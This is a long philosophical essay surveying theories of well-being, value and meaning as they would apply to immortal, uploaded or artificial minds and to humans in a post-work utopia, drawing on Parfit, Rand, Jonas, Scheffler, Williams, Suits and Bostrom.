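In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three types, a division that is now standard. As *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes him, hedonistic theories identify what is best for someone with what would make his life happiest, and desire-fulfilment theories with what would best fulfil his desires throughout his life. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The good things may include friendship and knowledge.

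**Hedonism.** Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Having all one's desires fulfilled is not itself a pleasure, so a being that lacked nothing might have a life that was wonderful for it or one that had no value for it, depending on how it felt. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. A familiar objection is that a long enough life would then make up for almost any dullness. Suppose a good human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, or 8,000 units, and a barely sentient oyster gets a hundredth of a unit a year. After 800,000 years the oyster will have had as much pleasure as the human. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. No actual oyster lives that long, but minds that could last for millions of years might face such a choice.

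J. S. Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of low pleasure can equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. Critics reply that if intensity and duration determine how pleasant something is, Mill must be valuing something besides pleasantness. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its users whatever experiences they thought best, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to actually do things, which is also why the cook might refuse the pill. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from caring about novels and friends for their own sake than from aiming at pleasure directly, which could explain why most of us recoil from the machine even if pleasure is all that is good for us. The encyclopedia's entry warns against dismissing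 hedonism too quickly because of this one example.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well if their desires come true, whether or not this produces any feeling. They owe much of their popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to what people choose. On such a theory, a being with every desire fulfilled would seem to have a perfect life. However, the death of desire principle, which says that a desire ends when the person knows it has come true, raises a problem of timing. While a cook wants to finish her stew, she has not finished it, and once she knows she has, she no longer wants to. If only the fulfilment of present desires counts, it is hard to find the moment at which she benefits. Desire theorists can instead count the fulfilled desires of a whole life, or reject the principle, as Chris Heathwood does.

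Counting desires over a whole life has a strange consequence for beings that run out of them. Suppose a mind gets everything it wants in its first century and then lives contentedly for another ten thousand years without wanting anything. On a desire theory, those ten thousand years add nothing good or bad to its life. A hedonist would call them excellent if the mind enjoyed them.

The encyclopedia's entry makes a more basic objection, citing Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a good thing to have done, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy their desire. If so, things could still be good for a being after it had stopped wanting them.

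On **objective list theories**, how well a satisfied being's life goes depends on what that life contains. Friendship and knowledge are good for the being even if it has long since stopped wanting them. If it is alone and knows nothing, its contentment does not make up for this. Many people find it élitist to claim that something is good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid theory, in which friendship and knowledge benefit people only if they also bring pleasure or fulfil a desire.

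It is also unclear whether the same list should apply to humans and non-humans. Most philosophers think that one account of well-being holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly, perhaps including AI systems, but others think that humans and non-humans need different accounts. Some list theorists hold that things are good for people because they perfect human nature. The grid system has no human nature, so anyone applying this version to it would first have to decide what its nature is.

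The theories disagree most about beings that have some of these goods without the others:

| | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would count as good for a being after want | Pleasure | Whatever fulfils its remaining desires | Friendship, knowledge and so on |
| A cook with friends, who enjoys her life and has what she wants | Good | Good | Good |
| A grid system that feels nothing and gets the steady current it wants | Nothing is good for it | Good | Little or nothing, on a list made for humans |
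| A mind in constant bliss with no desires | Very good | Nothing left to count | Poor, unless pleasure is on the list |

No theory in the table makes material want necessary for a good life. Desire theories come closest because they require desires, but a desire for a friend to be well or for a proof to be correct meets that requirement as well as a desire for bread does.

### The easily satisfied mind

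Many people are bothered that the desire theory rates the grid system well. The system wants one thing and gets it. The uploaded violinist might have a thousand desires, some of them very difficult, and see 900 fulfilled. If well-being is the *proportion* of desires fulfilled, the grid system scores 100% and she scores 90%, yet nearly everyone would say she has the richer life.

A desire theorist could count the *number* of fulfilled desires instead, and subtract the frustrated ones. The violinist then gets 800 and the grid system gets 1. But if the system forms a fresh desire for a steady current every second, it fulfils more than 31 million desires a year. Weighting desires by their strength doesn't help much, since a simple mind might want its one thing very strongly. Parfit showed that counting goes wrong even for ordinary people. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a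 very strong desire for more every morning, and severe suffering in anyone who goes without. If the drug is free and never runs out, an addict fulfils 365 strong desires a year that she would not otherwise have had, but that hardly seems a reason to start taking it.

Defenders of desire theories usually reply by giving priority to "global" desires, which are about one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicts, and this preference outweighs the desires the drug satisfies each morning. The reply works less well for the grid system than for the drug, because the system may have no desires about its life as a whole, or may want to spend its whole life holding the current steady.

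Another reply appeals to what someone would want if she knew all the relevant facts. An orphan raised in a monastery who knows nothing of other lives may choose to stay only out of ignorance. But information does not change every desire. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. The grid system could learn everything about string quartets and still prefer a steady current. If only a better-informed version of the system would want a string quartet, the actual system would not benefit from one, because on these theories a being benefits only from the fulfilment of desires it actually has.

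Some defenders accept the conclusion that if the mathematician really is well informed and free of neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her, and that the grid system is doing as well as anything could by its own standards. They can soften this by separating what is good for a being from what is good in other ways. One can regret the loss of a Vermeer, for example, without thinking the loss was bad for the painting. Similarly, one can agree that the system's life is perfect *for it* and still think that a world full of such systems would be worse than a world with music in it.

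This defence seems reasonable, but it leaves the desire theory unable to explain by itself why the violinist's life seems so much more worth having. A being that could rewrite its own desires could also get a perfect score under the theory by wanting less.

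## Whether valuing requires something to lose

A being that has everything it wants may still be able to lose it. Two writers have argued that valuing anything requires this possibility of loss. The novelist Ayn Rand argued in 1961 that a being that nothing could harm would have no values. More recently, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that people can be confident that things matter only because their time is limited. If either is right, a post-singularity being could become so safe that it no longer valued anything.

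### Rand's indestructible robot

Rand's philosophy, Objectivism, centers on the individual's life and happiness. In her essay "The Objectivist Ethics," she imagined a robot that moves and acts but that nothing can change, damage or destroy. She concluded, "It could have no interests and no goals." Stolyarov quotes the passage in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

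Her reasoning, as one can piece it together from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) and from Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
2. Only a being that faces an alternative can have values.
3. The basic alternative, on which all others depend, is life or death.
4. Only living things face that alternative.
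5. The robot cannot die, so it has no values.

Rand also concluded that survival is the ultimate value of every living thing, and that people must justify everything else they value, from food to fine art, by showing that survival requires it.

Huemer rejects the claim that values require alternatives. He argues that a million dollars would still be worth having if he were certain to receive it tomorrow and could do nothing to prevent it. Rand could reply that she defined a value as something one *acts* to gain or keep, and that nobody needs to act for money that is coming anyway. But then her conclusion is only that the robot would have nothing to act for. It might still be glad of things, like the man who knows that his friend will always be well.

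Huemer also denies that only living things face destruction. Houses burn down, and a cloud has to absorb more water to last. According to the encyclopedia, Robert Nozick (1971) made a related objection, that Rand begs the question by assuming that a non-living thing cannot be harmed. The encyclopedia adds that real robots can break, sometimes because they did their own work badly, so it is quite natural to say that they have values. This reasoning applies to the grid system, which could burn out if it let the current surge, but not to the indestructible robot.

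The most important question about that robot is whether every alternative really depends on life or death. Eric Mack objected that a person could treat survival as a means to a certain kind of life, such as one devoted to God or to the environment. Objectivists answer that consistently pursuing any ultimate end other than one's own survival would lead to death. This is doubtful even for humans, since a woman who lives for the sake of the forests has to eat to campaign for them, and may live a long life. The answer doesn't apply to the robot, because nothing it pursued could lead to its death.

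Huemer points out that natural selection favours whatever makes more copies of an organism's genes. Survival is therefore not obviously the purpose of living things. Pacific salmon, for example, stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. If organisms' behaviour shows what they ultimately value, salmon do not ultimately value their own survival.

Rand's theory also has trouble with people who are well looked after. Suppose machines keep the former bus driver alive whatever he does, and he spends his days playing chess. His chess does nothing for his survival, so it would seem to have no value for him, although he is as mortal as anyone. Rand could answer that by survival she meant the life proper to a rational being, which might include chess. Huemer objects that her argument was about literally staying alive, and that she never gave a criterion for what is "proper". The answer would also allow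 an indestructible robot to have values, because it could succeed or fail at living as a rational being should, and so would face an alternative.

### A robot with someone to look after

Rand stipulated that nothing could destroy the robot and that nothing could change it in any respect. Much of the example's persuasiveness comes from the second condition. To notice that a child has fallen into a river, a robot has to be in a different internal state than if she had stayed on the bank. A robot that nothing could change could not notice, learn or remember anything. It probably could not value anything either, but the same would be true of a mortal being that could not notice, learn or remember.

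A fairer test is a robot that can see, learn and decide but cannot be damaged or destroyed. Suppose it looks after a girl who is as fragile as any other child. It fetches medicine when she has a fever and stops her when she wants to walk on thin ice. Whether she lives or dies may depend on what it does, so it faces an alternative. It acts to keep her healthy, so her health is a value by Rand's own definition.

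Rand would presumably say that nothing is at stake *for the robot*, which will be in perfect condition whatever happens to the girl. Even if that is true and the robot has no interests, it might still have a goal. People can act for the sake of things that will never benefit them, like the woman who wants a forest to outlive her.

The robot may have interests after all. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, points out that valuing is risky, because people who value a thing are emotionally vulnerable to how it fares. A robot that values the girl in this sense will grieve if she dies. A hedonist would count its grief as bad for it, and a desire theorist would say the same about the frustration of its strongest desire. The robot therefore becomes vulnerable by valuing someone, whereas Rand thought that a being had to be vulnerable before it could value anything.

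An indestructible robot could have values even if it had no one in its care. Stolyarov argues that such a robot, with a mind like ours, could still paint, invent things and play games, because none of these activities depends on the threat of death. A chess player in perfect safety can still lose the game, and a painter can fail to get the light right. Valuing may well require that things can go badly, but it doesn't follow that the valuer must be able to die.

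### Staying alive as the origin of mattering

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, developed a subtler account of the link between value and life in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, a living thing must constantly take in new matter and get rid of old, or it falls apart. Things around it can therefore help or hinder its survival. A grain of sugar is food to a bacterium but makes no difference to a stone. Jonas thought that concern began with an organism's need to keep itself going, and that without such a need nothing could matter to anything. He did not think that correcting errors was enough. A homing torpedo adjusts its course towards a ship, but it has no need of its own to hit the ship.

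On this account, many minds besides Rand's robot would lack values. The grid system is easy to destroy, but it does not have to keep itself in existence. Engineers replace its parts, and switching it off for a year would not damage it. Jonas would probably have classed it with the torpedo.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a machine that might meet a condition like Jonas's. Their paper, *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, starts from the observation that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. Man and Damasio suggested giving a machine the goal of keeping its own body in working order. Animals do this through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that life requires. The machine's soft body would contain sensors to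 register damage and strain. The machine would judge its actions partly by how they affected its body, and Man and Damasio thought it might develop something equivalent to feelings.

This was a proposal, and it is not obvious that such a machine would care about its condition. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery runs low, but hardly anyone thinks it minds. A follower of Jonas could reply that a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery is undamaged, while an animal that runs out of energy dies. But if the maker added a part that melted whenever the battery ran flat, the vacuum cleaner would have to recharge to survive, and it would be strange if that alone made it care. If Man and Damasio are right, whether a machine cares probably depends on how richly it registers its own state and how much this affects its behaviour.

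Jonas's account is more convincing about where caring came from than about what it must always serve. Animals that ignored hunger and injury left few descendants, which would explain why caring began with food and safety. But people now care about string quartets, and parents sometimes die for their children. The uploaded violinist is a hard case for Jonas. She no longer eats or breathes, and technicians look after her hardware. If a mind can care about things only while it has a body to maintain, she stopped caring when she was uploaded, even if she practises as hard as before and weeps at the same slow movement. Someone could accept this and say that she only behaves as if she cared, but they would need a reason to think that uploading destroys feeling, beyond the fact that nobody needs to feed her.

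A defender of Jonas might say instead that she still maintains herself as a single agent. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, considers a suggestion of this kind, which he takes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A rational agent may have to stay unified against psychological forces that would divide it, and it would cease to exist if it failed badly enough. An upload could face that danger even without a body, and perhaps so could an artificial mind with conflicting aims.

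### Scheffler on limited time

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler argued that people's sense of what matters depends on their confidence that humanity will survive them. If they knew that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their own deaths, he suggested, many would lose interest in projects such as curing cancer. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he argued that people also need to die themselves to stay confident in the value of what they do. He thought it reasonable to fear death even though people need it.

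The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for IEET, sorts Scheffler's reasons into three. One is that people understand life as a series of stages. Learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for an adult, and Scheffler thought that accomplishments in general get their standing from the stage they belong to. Danaher objects that an endless life might also have stages. Some philosophers add that a life, like a story, needs an ending to make sense. Ferrero replies that a story or a piece of music can bring its parts together without stopping. A perpetuum mobile repeatedly resolves its harmonies as it continues.

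Another reason is that ideas such as loss, illness and danger get much of their meaning from our knowledge that we will die. Without those ideas, Scheffler thought, it would be unclear what we meant by health or safety. But much of what people dread has little to do with death. Ferrero lists pain, disappointment, and the loss of standing that comes from betrayal or neglect. An immortal would still suffer from a toothache or a friend's betrayal.

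Young children also seem to value things without thinking about death. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and learning new skills, although they have little grasp of their own mortality. Kolodny allows that children may understand more than they show, or value things in a less sophisticated way than adults. Taken at face value, though, his observation counts against the claim that a person must be aware of her own mortality to value anything.

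Scheffler's most serious reason is that limited time forces people to decide what is most worth doing. He doubted that values would guide them at all if nothing forced them to set priorities. A woman who trains as a surgeon usually gives up the chance to become a concert pianist. If she were immortal, she could do both, and the order would hardly matter. Greene quotes the philosopher Richard Wollheim making a similar point, that immortals would no longer ask whether to do this rather than that, only whether to do it before or after. Wollheim thought they would look for whichever activity the moment favoured, so weather reports would become immensely important to them.

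Ferrero accepts that people need hard choices to have anything like the values they have now, but he denies that those choices have to come from death. He thinks they require scarce opportunities, meaning that choosing one path permanently closes off another, and nothing the chooser could do later would fully make up for what was lost. For example, an immortal might have two immortal friends who leave for galaxies in opposite directions. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry those galaxies out of each other's reach, so she can follow only one friend and will lose the other forever, even though nobody dies.

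This kind of scarcity depends on whether choosing one option rules out others, not on how many options there are or how good they are. Someone with a thousand wonderful offers faces a great deal of scarcity if accepting any one rules out the rest, while a prisoner with two dull books faces none if he has time to read both. A mortal could also live without scarcity if her life were long enough for everything her world had to offer. So a limited life is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of choice Scheffler had in mind.

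Someone who lives for ever could still lose an opportunity for good, because infinite time does not guarantee that everything possible will happen. The odd numbers go on for ever without including two, and an endless life could similarly keep branching into new situations without returning to the old ones. Ferrero finds the assumption that everything possible will happen sooner or later in several writers on immortality, and in a story by Jorge Luis Borges about people who live for ever, but he finds no argument for it.

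Ferrero calls the idea of an endless life of hard choices a conjecture about what we can coherently conceive. He admits that the good things in such a life might run out, or that all its choices might be between bad options. If he is right, an immortal could have values we would recognise, but he does not claim that she would be happy.

### A symphony that can wait

Suppose that the uploaded violinist really is immortal, and wants to write a symphony. The longer she studies first, the better it will be. After n years of study its worth would be

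100 × n/(n + 1),

which is 50 after one year, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine. If she does not mind waiting, another year of study always seems worthwhile, because the figure never stops rising. If she reasons like this every year, she will never write a note. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called a problem of this type the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

A mortal composer would at some point have to start before it was too late. Greene suggests that an immortal could escape the paradox by being slightly near-biased, which means preferring good things to come sooner. Suppose that each year of delay takes 2% off what the symphony is worth to her. Its worth, as she sees it now, is then

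100 × n/(n + 1) × 0.98ⁿ,

which is highest at n = 7, where it comes to about 76. She will therefore study for seven years and then write. Many philosophers think that near bias is irrational, but Greene thinks that its power to solve problems like this one is among the best reasons for an immortal to have a little of it.

A deadline would also be enough, even if it isn't death. Greene imagines someone who, when she would otherwise have died, retires into a machine that keeps her euphoric forever. If she thinks what she does before retiring matters more than anything that happens in the machine, she has much the same reason as a mortal not to put things off.

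Suppose that the violinist's old teacher, an unmodified human, is giving his last concert on Saturday, and that hearing it is worth 10 to her. She had meant to spend Saturday studying. If she goes to the concert, the symphony will come a day later, and she loses about 0.004. If she stays at home, she loses the full 10 for good. She should obviously go, although the symphony is worth more than seven times as much to her. This fits Wollheim's picture quite well, because she can decide by noticing which of the two can wait, without asking which she cares about more.

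Then she learns that her sister is getting married on the same evening. Neither event will happen again, and even living for ever will not let her attend both, so now she does have to ask which matters more to her. Sending a copy of herself to the wedding would solve the problem only if she thought it was as good as being there. Scheffler thought an immortal would never have to make this kind of decision.

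Wollheim and Scheffler would be mostly right about an immortal in a world where everything could wait. Such a being would have a timetable and perhaps some impatience, but would rarely have to give up one thing for another. The violinist does face such choices, because some events in her world happen only once and sometimes clash. Some of them are unrepeatable because the people she loves are mortal. Greene makes a similar point about immortals who devote themselves to helping mortals. They can help any particular person only for a short time, so they have reason to hurry.

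### The Makropulos case

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a very long life would go wrong because of the limits of a person's character, not because it lacked deadlines. His example was Elina Makropulos, from a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir that keeps her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. By the end she is bored and indifferent to everything, and she stops taking the elixir and dies. Schopenhauer, by contrast, had blamed boredom on the satisfaction of wants.

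Williams explained her condition by distinguishing two kinds of desire. Some desires are conditional on staying alive. A man with a bad tooth wants a dentist to treat it if he is going to live, but he does not want to live in order to have it treated. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see his daughter grow up, do not depend on the assumption that he will be alive, and can give him a reason to stay alive. Williams called these **categorical desires**. On his account, Elina had run out of them.

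He thought that anyone who lived long enough would face a dilemma. Having a character means being drawn to some experiences and not others, so only a limited range will suit any one person. If her character stays the same, she will eventually have had them all and become bored. If she escapes boredom by changing her character, or by wiping her memory and starting again, it is hard to see how that later life would satisfy the desires that make her want to live now.

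According to another IEET article, Scheffler pointed out that this argument applies to a very long life as much as to an endless one. That makes it more relevant to post-singularity beings than his own, since lives of ten thousand years are much easier to imagine than lives that never end.

Greene replies that boredom is a state of the brain, and that people can already change such states without becoming someone else. Depression often takes away a person's reasons for living, but nobody thinks a patient who recovers with medication has become a different person. To show that boredom is inevitable, Williams would have to show that getting bored, even when a remedy is available, is part of a person's identity. People also seem to differ in how much repetition they can take. Greene imagines someone content to walk at dawn, work in the garden and drink a glass of wine at sunset every day. He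 also quotes Thomas Nagel, who could not imagine getting bored with life and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored.

Greene's main reply is that experiences bore us when they *seem* repetitive, and they seem repetitive only if we remember having had them before. Someone who has forgotten a restaurant can discover it again. Williams supposed that immortals would either forget nothing or lose all their memories at once between one stage of life and the next. But human memory fades gradually, and Greene suggests that a memory like ours would suit a very long life. If the violinist remembered only the past two centuries and returned to each pastime after three centuries, nothing she did would feel stale.

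Christopher Belshaw, in *Immortality, Memory and Imagination* (2015), argued that an endless life looks tedious only if we picture someone who can remember an enormous past and clearly imagine an enormous future. For a being who could remember and imagine only a limited stretch of time, life would feel much as it does now. Ferrero likewise describes a person who tries to make sense of only a certain stretch of her life at a time, and that stretch shifts as she goes on living.

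Whether this would satisfy Williams depends on what survival must preserve to be worth wanting. In the year 5000 the violinist might remember nothing of her life today and share none of her present aims, so she has little reason *now* to look forward to that year. But at every point in her life she would have aims for the next few decades, which would give her a reason to want to live through them. Similarly, a six-year-old could not have wanted anything in the life she will lead at sixty. If a life can still be worth continuing at sixty after such gradual change, it is not clear why the same could not be true at six hundred.

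Forgetting has a drawback, because it removes only the feeling of repetition. A mathematician might prove a beautiful theorem and then find the same proof in a three-hundred-year-old notebook in her own handwriting. She would have enjoyed the work as much as if it had been new, but if she also wanted to add something to mathematics, she would be right to be disappointed. Greene's remedy therefore works better for pleasures, such as dinners and gardens, than for achievements. Friendships probably fall in between, since old friends who had forgotten each other could become close again but would have lost what they had built together.

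### How safe a being could be

No physically possible being could be Rand's robot. A mind has to change to think, and anything that can change can presumably break down. A mind also needs energy, and the supply is finite. Stolyarov notes that humans who no longer aged could still die in plane crashes, and that people who lived for hundreds of thousands of years would have to worry about ice ages and supervolcanoes, which hardly anyone now expects to see.

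A being could still be extremely safe. Suppose that an upload's risk of destruction is one in a million each year. She would live for a million years on average, with an even chance of lasting about 693,000. But as long as the risk stays at that level, her chance of living for ever is zero. Backup copies around many different stars would lower the risk, although a flaw in their shared program could destroy them all. To have any chance of living for ever, she would have to keep reducing the yearly risk without end, fast enough that the risks for all the years added up to a finite total.

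Scheffler's argument has equally demanding conditions. Danaher points out that it concerns lives that are *necessarily* immortal, in which people go on existing whether they want to or not. Most advocates of life extension hope instead for something like a life without ageing that an accident could still end, or one that lasts until the person chooses to stop. Perhaps the nearest thing to a necessarily immortal being would be an upload whose guardians restored her from a backup every time she deleted herself, though even she would stop existing when the guardians failed or the energy ran out.

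Danaher thinks part of the argument would still apply to lives that were merely very long, and this seems right. A mortal who lived a million years could have fifty thousand twenty-year careers, so she would have little need to agonise over whether to be a surgeon or a pianist. Her hard choices would mostly be about particular people and events, which would pass as quickly as they do now.

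## What activity is for when nothing needs doing

People get up because they have to be at work by nine, and they cook because they are hungry. They rarely decide how to spend a day by thinking about death. If machines did everything that needed doing, a person could still face hard choices about whom to love and where to live, but have no particular reason to get up on an ordinary day.

The economist John Maynard Keynes anticipated this problem in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay about economic life a century later. He thought evolution had fitted human impulses to the struggle for subsistence, so if people ever won that struggle, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recalled that Keynes had expected people to become four to eight times richer and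 hardly need to work. Bostrom estimated that people now work perhaps 25% less than in 1930. They have spent most of the gains on consumption, much of it meant to outdo their neighbours.

Wanting more has kept people busy so far only because they could get more by working. A billionaire may always want a longer yacht than his rival's, but once machines do every job better and more cheaply than he can, working will not get him one.

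### The Grasshopper's Utopia

Bernard Suits, a Canadian philosopher, proposed in the 1970s that people with nothing to do would play games. The hero of his book *The Grasshopper* is the insect from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food, and who faces starvation when winter comes. The Grasshopper defends his way of life to his disciples, and to do so he has to say what a game is. His definition, which The Marginalian (2026) quotes in full, has four parts. In golf they work like this:

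- **The goal** is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning golf, namely that a ball is in a hole.
- **The means** are whatever the rules allow, which is mainly hitting the ball with a club.
- **The rules** forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. It would be much easier to carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
- **The attitude** is that the player accepts these rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits called it the "lusory attitude", from the Latin word for play.

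The attitude separates games from other roundabout ways of doing things. A woman who takes the stairs because the lift is broken is using an inefficient means, but she would take the lift if she could. A man who walks past a working lift to see whether he can reach the tenth floor in two minutes is playing a game. Suits defined a game more briefly as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects", since the definition also fits things nobody calls games, such as the race to the South Pole.

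Suits imagined a Utopia where machines supply every material good on demand, nobody has psychological troubles or lacks love and admiration, and nothing is left to discover. Any activity that people valued only for its results would be pointless there. Two of the inhabitants become restless anyway. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* retells the case of the first, a man who loves carpentry and builds a house by hand although he could have one instantly. By Suits's definition he is playing a game, because he has accepted a slow way of getting a house for the sake of building it. The other man makes science into a game by trying to answer a question himself. The computers already hold the answer, but he refuses to look it up, much as someone doing a crossword refuses to turn to the solutions.

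Suits concluded that games were what people would live for if they no longer had to do anything. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an account of Deborah Vossen's work on Suits, explains the reasoning. Utopians can do things only for their own sake, so when they get bored they have no choice but to play games. But some things done for their own sake are not games. The cook who makes stews on Sundays need not see her knife as an obstacle between her and a stew. If she wants an afternoon of cooking, the machine offers no shortcut, and she gives up nothing by ignoring it. Gossiping with her sister is not a game either. Suits does seem to have shown that *striving* could survive in Utopia, and that it would take the form of a game.

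He was not sure that people could bear this. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which the builders and the seekers decide that lives spent on games are scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than the machines' houses and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they ban the machines, and everyone comes to believe that the work is necessary. If somebody convinced them that they had only been playing, they would feel that their lives had been nothing. Vossen describes this as a choice between "delusion and oblivion". Her own solution is the experience of being "in the zone", completely absorbed in what one is doing. This describes well what players enjoy, but the absorption ends, and the builder may then wonder what the house was for.

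The lives of people who already don't need to work give us some evidence about whether people would despair in this way, but whether they would be right to despair is a philosophical question.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumed that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asked what they would have left to live for. They would be in a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort is not needed for any practical purpose. In an interview, he compared people to insects, whose hard outer shells hold their soft parts together. Having to earn the rent and brush one's teeth similarly gives a human life its shape, and nobody knows what shape it would keep without such chores.

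Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) distinguish two kinds of motive in *A World of Views*, a paper on society at the edge of the singularity. People act either because something is dangerous or lacking, or because they are fairly content but still want something more interesting. Abundance would weaken the first kind of motive but not the second.

Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of human redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work. According to a review by the writer Calum Chace, Bostrom allows that some jobs might last until machines became conscious, if customers insisted on conscious workers. He considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's answer is to build a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through pursuits such as the arts, sport, conversation and enjoying nature. In "deep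 redundancy", machines undermine hobbies too. Gardening and collecting antiques lose much of their appeal if a machine can almost immediately produce a better garden or find the piece a collector is missing.

Redundancy in either sense is a human problem. An artificial mind that balances a continent's electricity grid still has work to do, and would become redundant only if engineers replaced it with a better one. In a world of deep redundancy, the minds that do such work might have the clearest sense of purpose.

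Against futility Bostrom sets what The Independent reports as "five rings of defence". The innermost is pleasure. Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too easily because they picture an addict on a dirty mattress, and that many would change their minds if they could sample the pleasures a mature technology could offer. The next is the texture of experience, meaning what the pleasure is pleasure *in*, such as a beautiful landscape or a deep truth. Then comes activity done for itself. (Chace mentions a character in a Greg Egan novel who has rewired his brain to delight in carving chair legs, and has carved hundreds of thousands. Bostrom's view is that he has abolished his boredom but not the boringness of his life.)

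The fourth is artificial purpose, which is close to what Suits meant by a game. Bostrom also uses golf as his example, and stresses that the restriction on means has to be part of the goal. A golfer who only wants the ball in the hole should let a machine put it there, but no machine can do it for her if her goal is to get it there with a club and her own arms. The last ring is sociocultural entanglement, Bostrom's term for the reasons people have because of their ties to one another and to traditions.

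Bostrom suspects that there are also many "quiet values" that people now hardly notice, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but become visible only after sunset. These values may likewise become noticeable once nobody has to fight hunger or injustice. The idea is attractive, and people do often take up family history or gardening when they retire, but the comparison is not evidence that such values exist.

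### Exercise, study and raising a child

The former bus driver used to run every morning for his heart. Hammerton reports Bostrom's example of tiny robots that condition the body while its owner sleeps. With these, the driver gets a healthy heart without running, and perhaps a machine could give him the pleasant glow too. But it can't make it true that he ran up the hill. If he never cared about that, he will probably stop running. If he did, he can continue, but he will have to decide which kinds of help to allow, because his time up the hill now depends on what the robots did to his legs overnight.

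The blogger Scott Alexander, in his review of *Deep Utopia*, doubts that sport could survive in such a future. Suppose a computer could use a weightlifter's genes and training plan to predict exactly how much he could lift in two years. Only the few people with the best genes would compete, and any of them who missed a session, even for his mother's funeral, would lose. If everyone had an artificial body, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win. Organizers could ban unfair advantages, but Alexander thinks these would be hard even to define.

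This is a serious problem for contests, though less so for the driver on his hill. Many amateur runners know within a minute or two what time they will run, and they still race. Lederman points out that chess has never been more popular, although Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in the 1990s, and that nobody gave up the high jump when people learned to fly. Jason Polak, a reader commenting on Lederman's essay, objected that computers have made world championship chess duller because so much of it is now technical preparation. Some people do mind being beaten by machines. The Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to a Google program in 2016 and later retired, said there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated". But these machines outperform people, whereas Alexander's computer predicts what people themselves will do.

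People study to pass exams, to solve practical problems, to discover things that nobody knew, and to understand. A machine could presumably take over the first two. Discovery would go as well, since nobody can be the first to discover something that is already known. Lederman, who grew up thinking of discoveries as the great prizes of life, argues that this matters less than he once thought. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had been any worse, because what mattered was the people he saved. The example is persuasive about medicine but less so about a mathematician who cared about being first and not about any application, and Lederman admits that he would be inconsolable himself.

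Understanding is different because nobody can do it for someone else. A machine may have proved a theorem centuries ago, but a student who wants to know why it is true still has to understand it herself. Bostrom considers machines that could edit new knowledge directly into the brain. If that worked, she could have the understanding without studying, and only the slow process of working it out would be optional. Many people enjoy that process, but they would be choosing to do something they could skip, like the man who climbs when he could take the lift.

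Raising a child is the hardest case, because parents who do it themselves might harm the child. Arena's *A Solved World*, another review, describes the alternative as an AI nanny that is "flawed in all the right ways". Lederman reports Bostrom's conclusion that parents who loved their children might give up rearing them. If a mother will sometimes snap at her son and the robot never will, it seems selfish of her to insist on raising him herself. Chace adds that even if parents did all the work themselves, twenty years of it would take up only 2% of a thousand-year life.

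A machine could feed a child, teach him and be patient with him. Lederman replies that much of what children need is small-scale, and that the value people get from helping each other might outweigh the harm of doing it somewhat worse. That seems right for tying shoelaces, but wrong when worse help would leave a child frightened or ill. A boy who wakes from a nightmare may want his mother rather than the best available comforter, because she is the one who has usually come. If a robot had come every night since he was born, he might well want the robot. So the mother is irreplaceable only if she has already done some of the work that Bostrom thinks she should hand over. She could love her son without doing any of that work, but she can reasonably do a good deal of it for this reason, as long as he is not much worse off as a result.

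### Whether the loss can be made up

Reviewers of *Deep Utopia* disagree about how much all this is worth. Bostrom is optimistic partly because lives in his utopia would contain so much pleasure and beauty that these could make up for having less meaning. Hammerton's most important criticism is that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so nobody can tell whether the exchange is a good one.

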